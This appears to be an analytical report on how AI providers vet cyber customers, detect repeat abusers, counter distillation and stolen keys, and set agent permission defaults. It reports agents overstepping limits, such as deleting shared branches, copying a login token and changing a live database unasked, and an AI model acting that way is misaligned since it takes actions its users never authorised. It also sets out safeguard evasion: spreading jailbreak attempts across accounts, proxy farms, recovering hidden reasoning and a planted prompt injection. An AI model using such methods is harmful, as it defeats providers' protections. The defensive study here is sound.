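A provider can loosen a filter for verified customers without loosening it for everyone. This is most useful in cybersecurity, where a filter often cannot tell a defender's request from an attacker's. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or a thief who has copied it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work".

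Checking the customer gives the provider information that the request does not contain. Suppose 10,000 people want a model to write an exploit, of whom 9,900 are defenders and 100 are criminals. Refusing everyone stops the criminals but also turns away the defenders. If the provider instead checks applicants, and approves 90% of the defenders and 5% of the criminals, it helps 8,910 defenders and 5 criminals.

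If each of the 8,910 approved defenders does an amount of good *b*, and each of the five approved criminals does an amount of harm *h* that they could not have done with other tools, the scheme is worthwhile when 8,910*b* > 5*h*. For it to be a mistake, each criminal would have to do about 1,800 times as much harm as each defender does good. That is unlikely for help with a well-known flaw, but quite possible for a model that can attack a power grid. A provider should therefore check more carefully, and approve fewer people, as the help gets more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic both have tiers that work roughly this way.

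### OpenAI: from one check to two tiers

OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity on a web page, and companies could request access for a whole team. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the goal was "for very few users to need to join". Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that by April, OpenAI was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI split it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

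Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in. Individual adults, companies and governments can apply. Red is for penetration testing and advanced research into software flaws, and is not open to individuals. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and paying for a contract does not guarantee approval.

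The tiers remove different kinds of protection. When Blue launched, it removed the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol but not the model's own training to refuse, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

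| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference in this test because the model kept refusing. Blue may still help a great deal with its intended everyday work, which the test did not cover. But most of the added risk comes with Red.

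OpenAI has released several models since then, and Blue does not loosen the safeguards on the newest ones. This was the position in late November 2026:

| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
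| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets the same treatment on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has never applied. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval because of its abilities, which OpenAI rates "Critical" on its risk scale, a step above GPT-5.6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of customers because of concerns about misuse.

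Neither tier allows customers to resell their access or build it into a product for others. Without this ban, one verified company could pass on requests from thousands of people who had not been through the identity check. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an exception for approved partners, who can use the models in security products and in work for clients.

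### Approval does not switch anything on

A newly approved OpenAI customer gets standard safeguards until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular staff or, if the company's own software will use it, for a particular project. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that an organisation's default project is never eligible.

The request must then specify the weaker safeguards. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users turn on a switch that is off by default. Programs that use the API set the tier in the request. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra omits this setting, for example, standard safeguards apply.

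This is a very good default. If the paint shop's security staff had Daybreak, the shop's chatbot would keep its standard safeguards unless an administrator made a serious mistake. A security engineer can also use the weaker safeguards for one task and the standard ones for everything else. The drawback is that customers may struggle to tell why a request failed. OpenAI warns that a refusal could come from a wrong setting, an old key, or a rule that still applies after approval.

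Anthropic's equivalent scheme gives small customers looser access controls. Administrators on its Enterprise plan and its API must assign access to particular roles or workspaces, but on the cheaper Team plan, every user gets access automatically. Companies on the Team plan therefore cannot follow the advice in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* to give no access to people who do no security work.

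### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) showed how access changed the answer to one request. The user asked for a proof of concept for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A proof of concept is a small program that shows a flaw can be exploited, and defenders use such programs to test repairs.

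By default, either the request triggered a filter or GPT-5.5 refused it and offered safer help, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but still refused when the user asked for a test against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, wrote a program to attack the live address. It reported trying the program only on the deliberately vulnerable server, which it took over.

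Reserving live tests for the top tier gives limited protection, because someone who already has a working exploit can run it against a stranger's server without the model's help. The restriction is still worthwhile because it stops the model from running such attacks quickly and on a large scale.

In OpenAI's example, the model also had little information about the customer's right to run the test, because the request gave an address but not its owner. OpenAI's rules allow customers to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that trusted access does not set the limits of a particular job. Customers have to enforce those limits themselves.

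### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access. The organisations that maintain critical software got their Mythos models through a separate scheme, Project Glasswing. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
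| Applicants | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include Anthropic's most capable models, so they differ mainly in what customers may do, while OpenAI's tiers also depend heavily on which model the customer uses. Anthropic's approach is much better for an independent researcher, who can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work after showing photo ID and perhaps taking a live selfie. It also relies more on the safeguards to distinguish defensive work from attacks, and Anthropic warns that the safeguards will sometimes block work that a customer's tier allows.

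No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service with traffic until it fails), physical damage or the mass destruction of data. Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, though that will only catch people who state it. Approval has no effect on the biology filters.

By default, customers may use the program only for their own organisation's security. A firm that tests other companies' systems needs a second approval for each service, and its staff must review the results before clients see them. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet allow products that let users write their own prompts.

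Most customers must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists accepting more surveillance in exchange for using Claude without its filters, although some filters remain. The retained data could be valuable to a thief, because a penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client has not yet repaired. Anthropic exempts some organisations from the retention requirement and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control.

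OpenAI handles retention separately from trusted access. When it does not keep a customer's data, it adds checks that can block individual suspicious requests.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest customers

Criminals have a reason to steal any approved account, because it gives them weaker safeguards. In the example with 10,000 applicants, the provider approved 8,915 accounts. If thieves took over one in 1,000 of these in a year, about nine criminals would get in that way, compared with five who deceived the identity check. Stolen accounts become a bigger problem as a scheme grows, however good the check is.

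The best defence is a login that a fake website cannot capture. OpenAI requires individuals with Daybreak to have a physical security key, a small device they use to sign in. It moved the deadline for existing users from 1 September 2026 to 1 October. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will extend the rule to Defense Access on 15 December.

A security key does not protect an API key, which a thief can copy from a badly secured server. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI therefore normally accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. Anthropic is phasing out long-lived API keys in the program. These measures are sensible, but they will not stop an approved employee from misusing the account or letting a friend use it. Anthropic's limits on user numbers make sharing somewhat harder. An API customer that exceeds its limit loses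 access in all its workspaces until its number of users is back within the limit.

Identity checks can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after finding a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not say what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. If the fault had let people through without a proper check, strong logins would not have helped, because the credentials would have belonged to the wrong person.

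Even a perfect identity check doesn't show what a customer intends. In May, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards would still block credential theft for customers with trusted access. Three months later, it presented as a success an answer in which GPT-5.6-Cyber helped bypass a Mac's password protection and read a browser's login data. A penetration tester may well need such a program, but a thief could use the same one. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should make the model less likely to attack the wrong system by mistake, but it does little to stop a customer who lies about the scope.

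The main reply is that verified people have more to lose. A provider that knows a customer's legal name can close the account and help the police, which should deter some criminals. Both companies also monitor for misuse after approval, and OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews suspicious activity. Monitoring works less well against a patient attacker whose requests look like ordinary testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may also flag honest researchers.

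### Who counts as a defender?

A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but someone who finds flaws alone may do equally useful work and have much less proof of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude individuals from their more permissive tiers, and OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

Organisations could reasonably be treated differently from individuals, because their administrators can remove a dishonest employee and Anthropic expects organisations with Red Team Access to carry out background checks. But registering a company does not make its owner honest, and a skilled researcher should not need a company to do useful work.

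Under Anthropic's rules, a small testing firm can qualify with one recognised proof, such as a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and recent evidence of its work. A new firm with one tester and no public record could get only Defense Access.

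The companies also decide which kinds of work deserve trust. According to the October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic considers where an organisation operates and whether somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police forces. It reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government, so a European company that tests power grids may depend on that government's opinion to get access.

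claudenews (2026), in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use*, calls this discretion unavoidable but considerable. That seems right. Somebody has to decide, and publishing every detail of the test would help criminals pass it. But the companies could publish how many applicants they reject, by type and country, and let someone outside the original review hear appeals. At OpenAI, support staff can neither overturn a failed verification nor explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which is useful for someone who sent the wrong document but less so for someone whose line of work it distrusts.

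### Is there evidence of benefit or abuse?

The models behind these schemes can help defenders. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google released a fix. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model also wrote working exploits for 948 known flaws in Linux, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploits like these could help a defender work out much faster which flaws matter most, but they would also be valuable to a criminal who stole the defender's account.

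These results don't show whether the access schemes work, because OpenAI could have found the Chrome flaws without giving any customer access. A fair test would compare how many flaws similar security teams repair with and without verified access, and neither company appears to have published one. Project Glasswing comes closest to providing evidence from customers. claudenews reports that the project's partners verified 129,000 findings, but notes that these flaws have not necessarily been repaired. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently.

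There is also no published case of a verified customer using either scheme to carry out an attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the schemes are new and outsiders cannot see the logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many verified accounts they have suspended for misuse or how many have been stolen. Even without those figures, the case for the lower tiers is fairly strong, because much of the help they unlock is available elsewhere. The case for the highest tiers depends much more on trusting the companies' own checks.

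## How do operators find and stop users who keep trying?

Most customers never apply for trusted access, so a provider may know little more about them than an email address and a payment card. But it can watch what an account does over time, which often reveals more than any single request.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a studio in China that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and the studio advertised the service as fully human. Its standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the fraud, so a filter that scored messages one at a time had little to flag. The thousands of personas spread across many throwaway accounts were much stronger evidence of fraud.

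### What a shop can do and what only the provider can

The paint shop can start with a rate limit, a cap on how many requests one visitor may send in a given time. At 20 requests an hour, someone who wants to make 500 tries needs 25 hours, which gives the shop a day to notice, though each try is as likely to work as before. The limit depends on how well the shop can tell visitors apart, and someone without a login can often get a fresh allowance by changing network address. A spending limit covers all visitors together, so changing address does not get round it.

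Every question typed into a shop's chatbot reaches the AI provider under the shop's account, so 1,000 visitors look like one customer. Some providers therefore let operators attach a user identifier to each request, ideally a scrambled username that doesn't reveal who the person is. If one visitor keeps asking for something forbidden, the provider can block that visitor. Without identifiers, it may have to choose between tolerating the abuse and cutting off the shop.

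Either of them can also review stored conversations. No user is waiting for a reply, so a reviewer can use a slower, better classifier and read a week of messages together. Account scoring adds up signals that would mean little alone, such as two flagged requests, a disposable email address and a payment card that a banned account also used.

| Defence | The shop | The provider |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and spending limits | Per visitor, and for the whole chatbot | Per customer account |
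| User identifiers | Creates them and passes them on | Can use them only if the operator sends them |
| Review of conversations | Its own chatbot's | Those of all customers whose data it keeps |
| Account scoring | Simple counts of flags and requests | Can also compare payments, networks and timing across accounts |
| Bans | Its own visitors | Any customer, and linked accounts together |
| Sharing indicators | Can report abuse to the provider | Can exchange them with rivals, cloud companies and governments |

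Some of the better signals are simple enough for a small operator to check. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, advised companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. A shop with customer logins could do this in a spreadsheet.

### Forty-two accounts

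If a forbidden request gets past the filter 0.5% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 39% for 100 tries and 92% for 500. Someone who keeps trying for a few days will therefore probably get past the filter, even at the shop's 20 requests an hour.

Now suppose that the system flags 90% of failed tries and bans the account at the third flag. Each try has a 0.5% chance of success and a 0.995 × 0.9 = 89.55% chance of being a flagged failure. The other tries fail without a flag, so they don't count toward the ban and can be ignored. Among the remaining tries, the chance of success is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.8955), or about 0.56%. The attacker gets up to three of these remaining tries before the ban, so one account succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0056)³, or about 1.7%. The attacker needs about 42 accounts for an even chance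 of at least one success.

The ban makes an attacker use more accounts, but it doesn't limit their total number of tries. An even chance of success takes about 140 tries, which use up 42 accounts with the ban and one without it. Those 42 accounts cost the attacker $42 at $1 each, or $2,100 at $50 each. Halving the filter's failure rate would raise the number of accounts to about 83, which would cost the attacker almost exactly as much as doubling the price of an account. The price of a new account therefore matters as much as the filter. Halving the failure rate might take engineers months, and offering a free trial could cancel out the gain.

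Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically, abuse free trials and switch between accounts to get round usage limits, leaving the provider to pay for part of the attack.

Real attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate the number of accounts an attacker needs. Attackers learn from failures, and they can develop a jailbreak on somebody else's model and open an account only for the last step, both of which reduce the number. But a provider that notices ten accounts sharing a payment card can close all ten after the first violation, so the attacker has to buy cards as well as accounts.

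### The copying campaigns

The largest known test of these defences involved distillation, not forbidden questions. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival can also do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities this way. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with the model.

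Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Each request was harmless on its own. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning in full. An ordinary filter would not flag that, so the requests would not have counted towards the three-flag ban. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still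 running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The campaigns grew after February. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts in roughly six weeks, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (蕃新聞, 2026). In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July. That figure is more than nine times the February total for three companies, although some of the increase may reflect better detection.

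Dividing exchanges by accounts shows why rate limits alone could not have stopped this:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 |
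| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |

A limit of a few hundred requests per account per day would have obstructed Alibaba at its busiest, along with some legitimate programmers. But Moonshot averaged fewer than six requests per account per day, and any limit strict enough to stop that would make Claude useless to nearly everyone. The Moonshot accounts may also have carried other customers' traffic, which would make them busier than this average, but the operator of a large network can always spread requests across more accounts.

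Banning accounts did not stop Alibaba either. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one by one. This seems right, because a proxy service learns from every individual ban which of its accounts look suspicious. But the accounts keep working in the meantime.

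Another approach is to make each account less useful to a copier. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning, which is worse training material than the full version, but copiers found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign, begun in early July 2026, against the company's own models. The people behind it manipulated the models into reproducing the protected material, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

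NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to users suspected of copying a model. This would repeat the mistake Anthropic made with Fable 5's hidden restriction. Operators can avoid that mistake by summarising the model's reasoning for all users instead.

### How good is the evidence against the accused companies?

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story later that month. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI linked part of the campaign against its models to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

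Most of the evidence is in the providers' own logs, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The three US agencies support the accusation and name six companies, but they may be relying partly on the providers' data. They also get some dates wrong, listing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although those models came out in August and September 2025.

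Large-scale copying of models very probably happened, since OpenAI and Anthropic independently describe similar methods, but the exact totals are less certain. Attempts also come from outside China. Google (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies around the world to copy its models, and The Hacker News reports that one set of attempts on Gemini used more than 100,000 prompts.

Some of the accused companies can also buy access legally. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies including Alibaba, 蕃新聞 reports, citing the Financial Times. A provider that sells to an accused company's subsidiary has to look for copying in legitimate accounts as well as fake ones.

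### Stolen keys

An attacker who steals an account gets the victim's good reputation as well as their credit. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, accusing them of using stolen accounts on its Azure OpenAI Service. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into accounts. They then altered what the service would do and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, including sexual images of celebrities.

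A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the effect a "powerful deterrent", citing emails to its lawyers in which suspected members began blaming one another. The emails show that the lawsuit frightened them, but not that people stopped stealing keys.

Other criminals did continue. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media in spring 2026 entirely on stolen API keys. The hacker rotated between keys so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' requests. Suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Many stolen keys come from customers who accidentally published them in code, mobile apps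 or websites. One thief downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for secrets.

A spending cap limits this damage even when nobody detects the theft. Suppose the paint shop's chatbot normally costs $10 a day and a thief uses its key to spend $2,000 a day, or $42,000 over three weeks. With a cap of $30 a day, the total bill cannot exceed $630, and the shop would probably find out on the first day because its chatbot would stop answering. But an ordinary visitor could also silence the chatbot by using up its budget, so the shop needs per-visitor limits too. An email alert instead of a cap would keep the chatbot running, but it only helps if somebody reads it.

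A low cap is a good default for new keys because it protects customers who forget about a key, and those who need more can raise it. The cap should be hard to raise with stolen credentials. SecurityBrief describes a case Google reported in which an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, turned on AI services and then asked for higher quotas. The existing quota was evidently too small for the intruder, but it would not have helped much if the request had been approved automatically.

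The shop can reduce the risk further by keeping the key on its server, using a separate key for each product and, where the provider allows it, restricting each key to requests from the server's own address. If a key is stolen, the provider should cancel it but leave the account open, because a ban would punish the victim.

### What did bans achieve?

A ban often removes only one of an operation's tools. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.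 These employees could continue their work without ChatGPT.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that the campaign seemed to have reached fairly small audiences, so the ban probably prevented little immediate harm. OpenAI both banned accounts and blocked new registrations in response to a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. By the arithmetic above, blocking registrations could matter more than the bans, because it makes the next account harder to get.

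Bans also give operators information they can use to identify related accounts. Anthropic investigated an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. It traced the account's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used, and found that the account was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Whoever runs such a network has to replace its addresses, cards and email accounts after each ban, because reusing them would link the new accounts to the banned ones.

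In the clearest case of an attacker giving up, the Chinese company Zhipu abandoned an attempt to copy Fable 5's hacking skills because the model's cybersecurity filter spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they considered less well protected. Protecting Fable 5 therefore did not stop Zhipu from getting training data from other models. This gives rival companies a good reason to share indicators, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

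### How much should a provider keep?

A provider can review conversations later only if it stores them. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. A hospital or law firm has reason to want such a contract to protect confidential information, but so does a customer who wants to hide misuse.

Anthropic argues that it must retain some user data to offer advanced biology help safely. It reports that researchers linked to states of concern regularly evade its controls, including by abusing zero-retention arrangements. In two of its cases, researchers were designing toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. The biology filter let most of the work through, as Anthropic intended, because the filter is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic learned from what the researchers had shared with Claude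 that both projects had state support. It then banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region.

This is a strong case for keeping some records, but the same investigations show how much a provider can learn about its users. Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic could describe how one customer had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The customer believed that the request had gone to Moonshot's model. Anthropic writes that providers will gain "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It hopes that this will help governments, but it may also worry people who share private information with chatbots.

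A provider can look for persistent misuse without keeping every conversation. The provider that identified the February campaigns relied largely on network addresses, payments and timing, all of which can be stored without the text of any conversation. A provider could also keep only the conversations that a classifier flags and delete the rest after a few weeks. Or it can check requests as they arrive, as OpenAI does for trusted-access customers whose data it does not keep. But a provider that deletes conversations loses the chance to search them after somebody discovers a new jailbreak, and to notice slow patterns like that of the dating apps.

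A sensible default would be to keep conversations briefly, restrict which staff can read them, and offer zero retention only to organisations whose identity the provider has checked, because an attacker with 42 accounts would want new, anonymous accounts with no stored history. The paint shop can apply the first two rules to its own logs.

### Wrongful bans

If flags never expired, the three-flag rule would ban many honest users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests then has an 88% chance of getting at least three flags and losing the account. If flags expire after a day, someone who sends 20 harmless requests a day has about a 0.013% chance of a wrongful ban on any given day, but a provider with a million such users would wrongly ban about 130 of them daily. Because false flags cluster in certain professions, the same people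 would keep losing their accounts.

Threat reports are a poor guide to how often operators suspect legitimate customers by mistake. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were the most notable, so they involve confirmed attackers and leave out customers it wrongly suspected.

A provider can reduce the harm to honest customers by challenging an account before closing it. When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can ask for proof of identity, and it bans the accounts that fail. Most honest customers can keep working, though they have to hand over a document. The checks are not foolproof. Anthropic found one criminal who had automated identity checks on other websites, and another scheme that captured victims' sessions after they had verified themselves. But the checks make accounts more expensive and, unlike a stricter filter, don't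 block additional harmless requests.

People who lose an account need a way to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. The provider should tell them roughly what the problem was, such as suspected resale or a series of flagged requests, without listing the signals that led to the ban. Mistakenly banning an operator does more harm because it also cuts off every customer who uses its product. Except in an emergency, the provider should first warn the operator and give it a chance to remove the user responsible. This is much easier if the operator has been sending user identifiers to the provider.

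## What should an AI agent be allowed to do before anyone changes its settings?

An agent can do serious damage even when its user is honest, whereas filters and bans deal with people who set out to misuse a model. If a chatbot misunderstands a request, it writes a bad answer that the user can ignore, but an agent may run the wrong command, delete the wrong files or spend money. Agents also read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection.

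Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. Agents deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. They had taken more initiative than their users wanted, and no attacker was involved. An agent's defaults therefore have to guard against its own mistakes as well as adversaries.

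### Four designs

There are four main designs, and products often combine them:

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A permission prompt for every action that changes something | Whatever the user recognises as wrong | Whatever the user approves without reading |
| A sandbox with limited files and network | Damage outside those limits | Damage inside them |
| Automated review by a classifier | Actions the classifier recognises as dangerous or unrequested | The classifier's false negatives |
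| No checks | Nothing, apart from what the model's own training prevents | Everything else |

A sandbox is the only one of these that does not depend on anyone's judgement about a particular action. The operating system enforces the limits, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that they also apply to any program the agent starts. But a lot of ordinary work needs the network or files outside the sandbox. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability.

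### Fixing a web shop's code

Suppose the owner of the paint shop asks an agent to "fix the discount bug at the checkout". The agent reads the code, edits it, runs the shop's tests and installs a package that the project already lists. It then pushes (uploads) the change to the shop's shared code repository. Finally, it finds that some old orders have the wrong totals and, without being asked, tries to correct them in the live customer database.

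| Step | Prompts (Claude Code's Manual mode) | Sandbox (Codex's default) | Automated review (Claude Code's auto mode) | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the code | Asks | Runs | Runs without review | Runs |
| Run the tests | Asks | Runs without network access | Runs after review | Runs |
| Install the package | Asks | Asks | Runs after review | Runs |
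| Push the change | Asks | Asks | Runs after review | Runs |
| Change the live database | Asks | Asks | Blocks | Runs |

If the agent asks permission before every action, the owner sees five requests, and a real task might produce many more because the agent could run the tests dozens of times. The request that matters comes last and looks much like the others.

Codex asks the owner for permission three times, because the last three steps need the network. Inside the sandbox, it could still delete the shop's code without asking. However, Codex makes the folder that holds the project's version history read-only, so earlier saved versions survive. If a project has no version history, Codex recommends starting in a mode where it cannot edit anything.

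In auto mode, the owner would probably see no prompts, just a notification that the classifier had blocked the database change. Claude also gets a reason for the block and usually looks for a safer approach. With no checks, the owner might learn about the change from the agent's final message or from a customer.

In March 2026, the default rules of Anthropic's auto mode blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch, but the current manual says these pushes are allowed. Some web shops automatically publish whatever reaches the main branch, so an agent could change the live site without asking for approval. The owner can add a rule that requires approval for pushes, but Anthropic warns that it matches only the usual form of the command, so a push written another way would not trigger it.

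Suppose the agent reads a help page containing a hidden instruction to send the shop's payment key to a stranger. In Manual mode, the owner has to notice the unfamiliar address in the command. Codex asks for approval because the command needs network access. Auto mode's classifier should block the command as a data leak. With no checks, the shop relies entirely on the model to ignore the instruction.

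### Three products' starting settings

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews risky actions | A classifier | The user | Nobody |
| Commands | Run after review, with some exceptions | Run inside the sandbox | Run directly on the user's machine |
| Network access for commands | Subject to review | Off until the user approves | On |
| Sandbox | Optional | On | Optional |

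According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can by default write only to the project folder and temporary folders. It also searches a stored copy of the web instead of live pages, which reduces its exposure to prompt injection. Users can hand approvals to a second AI agent, Auto-review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews requests but doesn't give Codex more permissions, because the sandbox stays the same. OpenAI turns on Auto-review for its own staff but does not let any of them run Codex outside the sandbox.

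The sandbox greatly reduces how many actions the reviewer has to judge. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With Codex's default settings, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

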